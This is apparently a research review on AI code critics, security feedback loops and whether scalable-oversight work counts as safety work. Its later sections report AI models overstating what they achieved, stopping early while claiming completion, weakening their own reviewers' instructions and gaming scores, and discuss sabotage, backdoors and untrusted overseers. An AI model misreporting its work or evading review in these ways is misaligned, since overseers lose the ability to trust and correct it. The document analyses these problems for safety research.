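The security critic improved safety by 13.6 points and hardly changed helpfulness, while the helpfulness critic mainly improved helpfulness. The same generator can therefore gain much more on one measure than on the other, depending on the critic's focus. But the names of both measures are somewhat misleading. The helpfulness score reflected a model's preference, with no check that the programs worked. The safety score combined code security, as judged by a rule-based scanner, with refusals to assist in cyberattacks.

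### What happens when the programs have to work

Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran functional tests and simulated attacks in *SecReason*. They kept two generators fixed and compared several kinds of feedback. In one condition, they prompted the model to review its own draft for weaknesses. In another, a scanner checked the finished program and the model rewrote it in response to any warning. A third added INDICT's two critics to the scanner's warnings. SecReason, their own method, scans code while the model is still drafting it in its chain of thought and inserts a warning there. The table gives results for one generator, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on the SecCodeBench tasks.

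| Feedback | Works and secure | Works but insecure | Does not work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 80.0% | 9.2% |
| Self-review | 57.4% | 18.5% | 24.1% |
| Scanner warnings after the draft | 67.2% | 4.6% | 28.2% |
| Scanner warnings and INDICT's critics | 63.1% | 3.6% | 33.3% |
| Scanner warnings during drafting | 72.8% | 3.1% | 24.1% |

Every kind of feedback reduced the share of programs that passed functional tests. With scanner warnings after the draft, that share fell from 90.8% to 71.8%, but the share of working programs that were also secure rose from 12% to 94%. This is a very large improvement for someone deciding whether to use a program that has passed its functional tests, but a coding benchmark would show only the drop in working programs.

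The trade-off did not appear for the second generator, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, on another set of tasks. With scanner warnings, its programs became far more secure, and no more of them were broken than before. Adding INDICT's critics produced slightly fewer programs that were both secure and working than the scanner warnings alone, in all four combinations of generator and benchmark.

These gains depend on unusually good warnings from the scanner. Han and colleagues kept only tasks on which the generator had produced insecure code, and an AI agent wrote the scanner's rules by studying the two generators' programs for the full set of tasks. Rules written from half the tasks caught 97.0% of the insecure programs on that half but only 7.0% on the other half. With standard public rules, SecReason raised the share of secure, working programs only from 12.6% to 27.7% for Qwen and from 6.9% to 23.2% for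 Gemma. The experiment shows what a generator can do with accurate security feedback, but a team with an ordinary scanner should expect much smaller gains.

In 72% of the 187 programs that were still insecure after self-review, the model had identified the potential vulnerability in its reasoning but either fixed it incompletely or decided that no fix was necessary, for instance because the user had not asked for one. More knowledge of security would not have helped much in those cases.

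### Whether repeated revision adds or removes vulnerabilities

Other researchers have found that revision makes code less secure. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) started with ten C and Java programs that had passed security checks. GPT-4o revised each one ten times under each of four kinds of instruction, producing 400 programs. The researchers then looked for vulnerabilities with scanners and by hand.

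| Instruction | Vulnerabilities found | Critical ones |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make it more efficient | 124 | 37 |
| "Improve" it, with no details | 67 | 14 |
| Make it more secure | 38 | 7 |

Programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the early rounds and 6.2 in the last three. The paper's headline figure, a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, can't be relative to the original programs, because they had none.

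Shukla and colleagues started with only secure programs, so p is 1 in the earlier formula for revision. Revision could introduce vulnerabilities but had none to remove at first, so the experiment begins by measuring only damage. Han and colleagues started near the other extreme, with tasks on which at least 79% of the original outputs worked but were insecure. They measured mostly repair, so the two results are compatible. Shukla and colleagues also asked for new features and faster code without giving the model any test results, and they don't report whether the revised programs still worked. Their study is better evidence about unchecked rewriting than about repairing a specific fault.

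In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 24 programs in Python and Java. After ten rounds with GPT-4o, 43.7% of the sequences ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with. The share was lower for newer models: 10.5% for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. However, these figures count only serious vulnerabilities, so they don't show how much the models improved.

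The researchers then added a scanner that rejected any revision with new warnings. By the scanner's count, no sequence got worse. But a separate model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged that hidden weaknesses had increased in 20.8% of sequences, compared with 12.5% without the scanner. In one case, the generator was asked to simplify some code and deleted a function that checked users' input. The scanner did not flag the deletion because the remaining code matched none of its patterns for known vulnerabilities. If each method ran on 96 sequences, as the percentages suggest, the increase was from 12 sequences to 20, and it depends on one model's judgement. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a clean scan as proof of security.

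*Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) was a larger study that started from a more ordinary mixture of good and bad code. It followed 5,968 attempts by models to write and repair configuration files for cloud services, with up to five rounds of feedback from a scanner and a syntax checker. The average share of security checks passed rose from 73.2% to a peak of 83.4% in the fourth round, but in 13.8% of attempts, at least one check passed in one round and failed in a later one.

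Most of these cases are ambiguous because one check can apply to several parts of a file. If two storage units are encrypted and a revision leaves one unencrypted, the encryption check both passes and fails. Under a strict count, which ignores such cases, only 3.3% of attempts got worse on any check. That count misses real damage like the lost encryption in this example, so the true rate probably lies between the two counts. Earlier researchers reported the best result reached so far in each attempt, which can never fall and so cannot show any damage.

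Repair loops can therefore add and remove vulnerabilities in the same run, and studies need to report both. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) reports repairs, regressions and the net gain separately. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) tested 32 models and three agent frameworks, and found that spreading a task over several turns instead of making a single request led to less code that was both correct and secure, and more that was correct but insecure.

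### An experiment that would separate the effects

Security tests can show that a critic makes programs safer to use, but they don't show whether it helps a person decide which programs to trust. An experiment could measure that alongside coding performance:

1. Choose one generator, keep it unchanged, and have it write programs for tasks with hidden functional and security tests.
2. Plant one serious flaw in each of a random half of the programs that pass, making sure that the visible tests still pass.
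3. Have several critics comment on all the programs, including the ones that failed. One should be a placebo whose comments are equally long but about a different program.
4. Give each critic's comments to the generator, let it revise the programs that failed, and measure how many then pass the hidden tests.
5. Give the same comments to human overseers, along with the unrevised programs from step 2. Each overseer has a fixed time to accept or reject each program.

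The fourth step measures the benefit to coding, and the fifth measures the benefit to oversight. One critic might raise the pass rate from 60% to 75% but barely help overseers, who catch 52% of planted flaws instead of 50%. Another might raise the pass rate only to 63% but help overseers catch 70% of the flaws. An overseer should prefer the second critic, even though the first would score higher on a benchmark of finished programs.

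The researchers would also have to count how many sound programs the overseers reject. Otherwise, a critic that led overseers to reject every program would have a perfect catch rate. The planted flaws also need to vary. Researchers would learn more about sabotage if the people planting the flaws could study the critic first and choose ones it tends to miss.

Such a trial would be expensive, which may be why nobody has published one. If unaided overseers catch half the flaws, each group needs about 170 independent judgements of flawed programs for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%. At 50 minutes each, the typical time contractors spent in the CriticGPT study, these judgements would take more than 140 hours per group. Judging the sound programs as well would roughly double that time.

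Several studies contain parts of this design.

| Study | What varied | Did it count working programs? | Flaws to find | Who gave the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | The critic, with a fixed generator | Yes | The generator's own mistakes | The critic |
| Han and colleagues | The feedback, with fixed generators | Yes | The generators' own vulnerabilities | Automatic tests |
| McAleese and colleagues, appendix | Whether people saw critiques | No | Convincing wrong programs | Contractors |
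| Tufano and colleagues | Whether people saw a review | No | Planted problems in code | Developers |
| Saunders and colleagues | Whether people saw critiques | No, it used summaries | Flaws hidden on purpose | People |

On the coding side, Xie and colleagues come closest to measuring a safety benefit separately from coding skill. The revisions in their study improved far more than the critic's verdicts, which suggests that the safety and coding benefits can diverge. Saunders and colleagues come closest on the oversight side, but they didn't study code. CriticGPT's planted-bug test measured what the critic found but didn't measure what people decided after reading its comments.

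Han and colleagues' experiment would need the fewest additions because it already has fixed generators, several kinds of feedback and tests that separate working programs from secure ones. The missing step is to show people the working programs, with and without the warnings, and ask which they would accept.

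## Whether work that helps both should count as safety work

Suppose someone ran that trial and found that a critic raised the pass rate from 60% to 75% and the share of planted flaws that overseers catch from 50% to 70%. People could still disagree about whether a safety team should have built it, because a company that sells coding tools would have paid for the same critic.

Part of the disagreement is about what "safety work" means. It can mean any work that reduces the risk from AI, whoever pays for it, or work that deserves some of the limited money and time set aside for reducing that risk. Better headlights prevent road deaths, but a road-safety charity doesn't need to fund headlights that already sell well. The correlations that Ren and colleagues measured between safety and capability scores can't show who should fund work that improves both.

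Three imaginary projects will help in comparing the arguments:

- **The prompt:** a new wording of the request to revise, which raises a coding agent's pass rate by five points.
- **The failure study:** an investigation of which bugs AI reviewers miss, and how this depends on who wrote the code and how the reviewer sees it.
- **The flaw finder:** a tool that shows a human reader where a code change could hide a deliberate weakness, if possible with an input that triggers it.

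### Supervision has to keep pace with ability

The most common argument for counting such work as safety work is that people can't do without it:

1. AI systems are taking on work that people cannot judge well unaided.
2. What people can judge unaided does not grow as AI improves.
3. People cannot reliably correct a system whose work they cannot judge.
4. People therefore need methods that extend their judgement, even if the same methods make AI more capable.

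Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and previously co-led a similar team at OpenAI, relies on the second premise in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. In her talk on code review, Trębacz used the term "oh no zone" for the point at which AI-written code exceeds what humans can check.

The AI researcher David Krueger argues in *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* that people don't have to accept AI systems whose decisions nobody could fully assess. A common example in the field is an "AI CEO" that would run a company. Krueger wants broad agreement not to build one, and he wants researchers to make AI reliable at simpler tasks, which people feel able to judge by themselves or with conventional tools. From that point of view, he writes, scalable oversight looks mostly like capabilities research.

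A commenter replied that the danger comes from training smarter models, whether or not anyone puts them in charge of companies. If a model is clever enough to run a company, a small change in its training could lead to a catastrophe, even if its owners had used it only for simple tasks. The commenter would rather stop developers from building such models, and thought discouraging research on supervising them was counterproductive. Another commenter defended Krueger's position, arguing that a society worried enough to limit the size of models would probably limit their uses too. A different commenter pointed out that Krueger's alternative also advances capabilities, since he expects it to require models that learn from fewer examples.

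Companies already merge more AI-written code than their staff can read closely, so it is late to choose Krueger's alternative for code, and the argument from necessity is strong. But that argument supports only methods that extend human judgement, and a loop that silently repairs programs does not extend it.

### Better feedback makes AI more useful

Flawed feedback in training teaches a model to game its tasks, which also makes it less useful. People will need AI for difficult work, including safety research. Some safety researchers therefore think oversight research reduces risk mainly by making AI better at this work.

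Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, reports in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) that on hard tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often overstated what they had achieved, played down problems, or stopped early and said they had finished. He thinks flawed feedback in training rewarded this behaviour on tasks that are hard to grade. Safety research includes many such tasks, so he expects the problem to slow it more than it slows capabilities research.

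Greenblatt also argues that a model that wastes part of its ability is more dangerous than one that does the same amount of useful work without the waste. If good feedback lets a small model do a security review well, a lab doesn't need a larger model for the job. He expects the risk of scheming to depend mostly on a model's underlying capability, and less on how well training has taught it to apply that capability.

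One objection is that more useful models also speed up capabilities research and earn companies more money. Greenblatt shares this concern and expects companies to fix the most visible problems for commercial reasons. In April 2026 he gave a 70% chance that the faults he had seen would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his. He thought it very likely that similar faults would persist on tasks where experts disagree and no program can check the answer.

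How much safety research benefits also depends on how companies fix the problem. If they collect better labels for tasks that are easy to verify, safety research may gain little. Methods like scalable oversight would help with the parts of safety research where people mostly agree. Training that generalises broadly could solve most of the problem, as long as models weren't scheming.

Greenblatt therefore wants safety researchers to work on the tasks that are hardest to check and leave companies to handle the faults that appear in ordinary software engineering. This makes code a poor example for the argument from usefulness. A better code critic would help safety research in this way mainly if its method also worked where there are no tests.

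### A check that people will use

Trębacz and colleagues conclude that "safety requires adoption" and try to keep the safety tax low, meaning the time and inconvenience that a safety measure imposes on its users. They also value wide use as a source of evidence. Internal use of their code reviewer exposed inconsistencies in evaluation data they had trusted.

Simple arithmetic supports this view. A reviewer that catches 60% of the serious bugs in the code it reads, and reads 90% of code changes, catches 54% of all serious bugs. A stricter one that catches 90%, but annoys developers so much that they run it on only 20% of changes, catches 18%. On this view, commercial appeal helps the safety benefit reach people, so it would be odd to hold it against the project.

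The calculation changes for sabotage. If the popular reviewer favours precision so strongly that it catches only 10% of planted flaws in the code it checks, it would catch 9% of all planted flaws even with wide use.

A high safety tax is sometimes acceptable. Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, which describes OpenAI's earlier plan to have AI do alignment research, argues that the tax matters less for a system that does not compete in a market. A lab could likewise accept a slow and suspicious reviewer for the few changes that affect its own security. The adoption argument is therefore stronger for tools that developers choose for themselves than for checks that an employer can require.

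### What companies would do anyway

Companies earn money from models that write correct code, so they have good reason to build code critics. If they would do so without help, a safety researcher who joins in adds little. A commenter on Krueger's post argued more generally that profit-seeking companies will prioritize better supervision once it becomes feasible, so alignment researchers should work on problems that companies neglect. The commenter made an exception for better supervision on questions of human values. Greenblatt reaches a similar conclusion about some work on sloppy AI and thinks it may be better to press companies to move their own staff onto the problem.

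But if companies would have built the critic anyway, the researcher also did little to speed up AI. What a project adds, for good or ill, is:

```
effects with the project − effects without it
```

Suppose a safety researcher's paper lets a company release a critic in nine months instead of twelve. The paper has added three months of the critic's benefits and harms. If nobody else would have measured the critic's blind spots for five years, a study that measures them now adds five years of that knowledge.

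Krueger considers the defence that if safety researchers don't work on scalable oversight, someone else will. He warns that this reasoning needs extreme caution, because at certain points one group's decision can change what everyone else regards as acceptable.

Researchers have already had this argument over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model based on people's ratings of its answers. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defended his work on the method at OpenAI. He guessed that his work there on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. A critic estimated that ChatGPT alone had led to something like $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, and credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano replied that the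 conversational format and easy access mattered more, and that people would soon have noticed how good the models were anyway.

Another critic argued that if RLHF was inevitable, Christiano's work on it can't have done much good either. Christiano answers that basic methods have to exist before anyone can study how they fail. This is plausible for code too, since nobody could have measured how coding agents game their tests before coding agents existed. But the argument only justifies building the first few systems of a kind, and researchers who want to study self-correction loops already have many to choose from.

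### Trusting the assistant that does the checking

Krueger later added that capabilities were not his main worry. He is more concerned that the case for AI-assisted oversight may be circular:

1. People judge a new system safe because an AI assistant helped them check it.
2. The assistant's help is good evidence only if the assistant is safe.
3. Nobody yet knows how to build an assistant that is safe in the first place.
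4. The judgement that the new system is safe therefore has no foundation.

He compares this to a proof by induction with no base case, which shows that each case follows from the one before but establishes nothing until somebody proves the first. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) describes the same chicken-and-egg problem in plans to hand alignment research to AI. Each generation of models could pass its blind spots on to the next. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that good behaviour in a chatbot is very little evidence of how a more capable model will behave when it works independently.

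Leike answers that the assistant has to be good enough at a narrow task but doesn't have to be fully aligned, and that people can throw away any of its work they can't rigorously evaluate. His clearest example is a system that proves theorems, since a proof checker can verify its proofs.

This works wherever checking work is easier than doing it. Leike thinks alignment research is easier to check than to do, and points to an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper there takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of papers would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees can agree on a wrong verdict.

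Leike himself doubts that checking code is always easier than writing it. If a program might be malicious, running it could be dangerous, and finding a hidden flaw by reading alone could take longer than writing the program again. He also points out that someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a back door in a model, and a reviewer who has never heard of this trick would miss it.

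The answer to Krueger therefore depends on what the assistant reports. Anyone can confirm a reported wrong output without trusting the assistant, but a report of no faults has to be taken on trust. An untrusted assistant can give good reasons to reject a program but much weaker reasons to accept one.

Krueger's post contains a partial remedy, in which people judge a system once unaided and once with AI assistance, and deploy it only if both judgements are favourable. Suppose unaided reviewers miss 50% of flaws and assisted reviewers miss 30%. Together they miss at most 30%, or 15% if their mistakes are independent. Even if the assistant always lied, the two reviews would catch every flaw that the unaided reviewers caught, provided those reviewers had not seen the assistant's comments, so human judgement would be the base case. But the remedy takes up scarce reading time and rejects more sound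 programs, so it suits a small number of important changes better than routine ones.

### Research that more people cannot speed up

A project might advance safety more than it advances capabilities and still do harm. Some alignment researchers argue this using a simplified model of the work needed to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

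In the model, the task takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 consist of separate five-year pieces, which 180 people could in principle finish in five years. More realistically, it might take 1,800 people ten years, if only a tenth of them do the work correctly, and only half the time. The remaining 100 person-years form four strands of 25 years each. Researchers can work on the strands at the same time, but each step within a strand depends on the one before, so adding people can't shorten it. The whole task therefore takes at least 25 years.

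Now suppose that AGI is 26 years away. A project completes all 900 person-years of separate pieces but brings AGI two years closer. Each strand then gets 24 of the 25 years it needs:

```
900 + 4 × 24 = 996 of 1,000 person-years
```

The research is 99.6% complete when AGI arrives, and it has failed. Someone who counted two units of safety progress for each unit of capabilities progress would have called the project a success because they treated all safety research as interchangeable.

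The conclusion depends heavily on when AGI arrives. If it is 40 years away, researchers can lose two years and still finish the strands. If it is 20 years away, they won't finish in time with or without the project. Losing two years changes the outcome only if AGI would otherwise arrive between 25 and 27 years from now.

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so it is better to work with probabilities. Suppose it is equally likely to arrive at any time between 5 and 45 years from now. The strands then have a 50% chance of being finished in time, and a two-year delay lowers this to 45%. Suppose also that when the strands are finished in time, there is a 60% chance that the other research is ready too. Without the delay, the overall chance of success is 30%. The table shows what happens if a project delays the strands by two years but improves the other research.

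| | Strands finished | Other research ready | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 50% | 60% | 30.0% |
| Project with a small benefit | 45% | 65% | 29.3% |
| Project with a larger benefit | 45% | 70% | 31.5% |

With these invented numbers, the project is worthwhile if it raises the 60% above about 67%. A project that took away four days, Christiano's guess for his own work, would lower the chance of finishing the strands by only about 0.03 percentage points.

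The argument holds only if some essential research is hard to speed up and people must finish it before AGI arrives. The project must also bring AGI meaningfully closer without contributing to that research. To support the assumption that some research is slow, proponents cite examples such as general relativity, which they think required someone to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. They also accept some theoretical work that might advance capabilities, because it contributes to the slow research.

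Christiano expects most of the effective safety work to happen once researchers have systems close to the dangerous ones, because they can then observe serious reward hacking and deception directly. If he is right, the early years are worth less than the model implies. Leike's plan also depends on AI being able to do much of the research that now takes people a long time. Proponents of the serial argument answer that once such AI exists, humanity will probably have only a few years left, which is too little time for a field to go through several generations of ideas.

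Many people now expect AGI in much less than 25 years. If they are right, the model, taken literally, implies that the long strands cannot be finished in time unless development slows down or AI shortens them. This weakens the case against any one small project, but strengthens the case for slowing AI development as a whole.

The argument is still a useful warning against vague claims of net benefit. Most of the safety benefits of work on code critics have yet to appear, so researchers can easily convince themselves that whatever they already wanted to do is good on balance.

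### Speeding up the abilities that alignment needs

Some researchers want to speed up certain abilities on purpose, rather than only accept capability gains as a side effect. Greenblatt expects people to depend on AI for most safety research once it becomes capable enough, so he wants safety researchers to improve its conceptual work, while taking care that this helps safety more than it helps capabilities. Leike similarly hopes to automate tasks that matter more to alignment, such as working out which concepts the field needs. He also expects automation to make it easier to move resources, since a company could respond to a safety problem by giving computing power to automated researchers. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, adds that automated researchers that run experiments could test and improve oversight methods, which would help with the more conceptual work.

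Critics reply that the same weaknesses hold back safety research and capabilities research, so a model that reasons better about problems with no known answer will be better at both. Gains also spread unexpectedly. Asking models to think step by step, which seemed a harmless way to get more careful answers, helped inspire the training methods behind today's reasoning models. The critics also suspect that a lack of trustworthiness will limit automated safety research more than a lack of ability. If so, making models better at the research before anyone can trust them with it would leave the main obstacle in place.

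These arguments affect how the field should divide its effort. In a comment on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, someone who seems to work at an AI lab wrote that the safety community is "overinvested in scheming research relative to scalable oversight research". The commenter argued that models now fail mostly through learned bad habits on tasks that are hard to evaluate, and show little sign of pursuing hidden aims. Dangerous scheming may therefore first appear in more capable models than people expected, perhaps after AI can already do alignment research at a human level.

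Greenblatt agreed with much of this but drew a different conclusion about priorities. He attributed perhaps a third of the risk to scheming by models that can't yet replace human researchers, and two thirds to later stages. He still favoured putting about 1.5 times as much effort into the earlier risk as into the later one, because work on the later stages is harder to separate from general capabilities research.

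The comment dates from April 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents' apparent interest in how they were scored is evidence of gaming, not of long-term hidden aims. But it makes the commenter's claim that current models do not actively work out how to get a high reward harder to defend.

None of this is a case for funding research on code self-correction in general. The commenter wants more research on tasks that are difficult to evaluate, but much of the work on self-correction loops uses short programs with hidden tests.

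### Three projects compared

The table applies each argument to the imaginary projects.

| Argument | The prompt | The failure study | The flaw finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision must keep pace | Doesn't help people judge code, and gives them more of it to accept | Shows which reviews deserve trust | Extends what a reader can find |
| Better feedback makes AI more useful | Gives better code, but no better feedback for training | Reveals which feedback to fix | Helps if developers also use it to grade training tasks |
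| People must use it | Very easy to adopt | Depends on teams acting on the results | Depends on how many false alarms it raises |
| Companies would do it anyway | Very likely, and soon | They may measure this, but have little reason to publish it | Partly, since customers ask more often about ordinary bugs |
| The assistant may be unsafe | Leaves the model's reliability unknown | Avoids the problem if trusted verifiers do the grading | Safe for flaws that a person can confirm, but not when it finds nothing |
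| Some research can't be hurried | Small cost, no contribution to slow research | Small cost, and mostly work that many people can share | Small cost, and mostly work that many people can share |

The prompt is coding work. It may prevent some harm, because programs with fewer mistakes cause fewer accidents. But a company would pay for it, and an overseer learns nothing from it about which programs to trust. It would help overseers more if its designers also reported how many correct programs it broke and how many incorrect ones passed the visible tests. Those measurements would be the safety contribution, and they would be just as valuable if the prompt had failed.

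The failure study has a good claim to safety funding even though companies could use its results to build better products. Greenblatt's experience suggests what it might look for. Some of his AI reviewers accepted misleading reports of success even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. When one AI launched another as its reviewer, it sometimes gave instructions that led to a less critical review. With tailored prompts, he resolved about 80% of one fault and 50% of another. The study could measure how often such failures happen outside his projects.

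Publishing the results carries a risk, because a person or a model could learn from them where reviewers look least. The researchers could reduce this risk by publishing the miss rates but sharing specific examples only with teams that run reviewers.

The flaw finder fits the argument from necessity best, but it has more ways to fail. It would raise many false alarms, so it is better suited to changes to login systems or model-monitoring code than to every pull request. It also needs a trial with human readers. A funder who can pay for only one project should probably start with the failure study, because the flaw finder's designers would need that study's results to know where people most need help.
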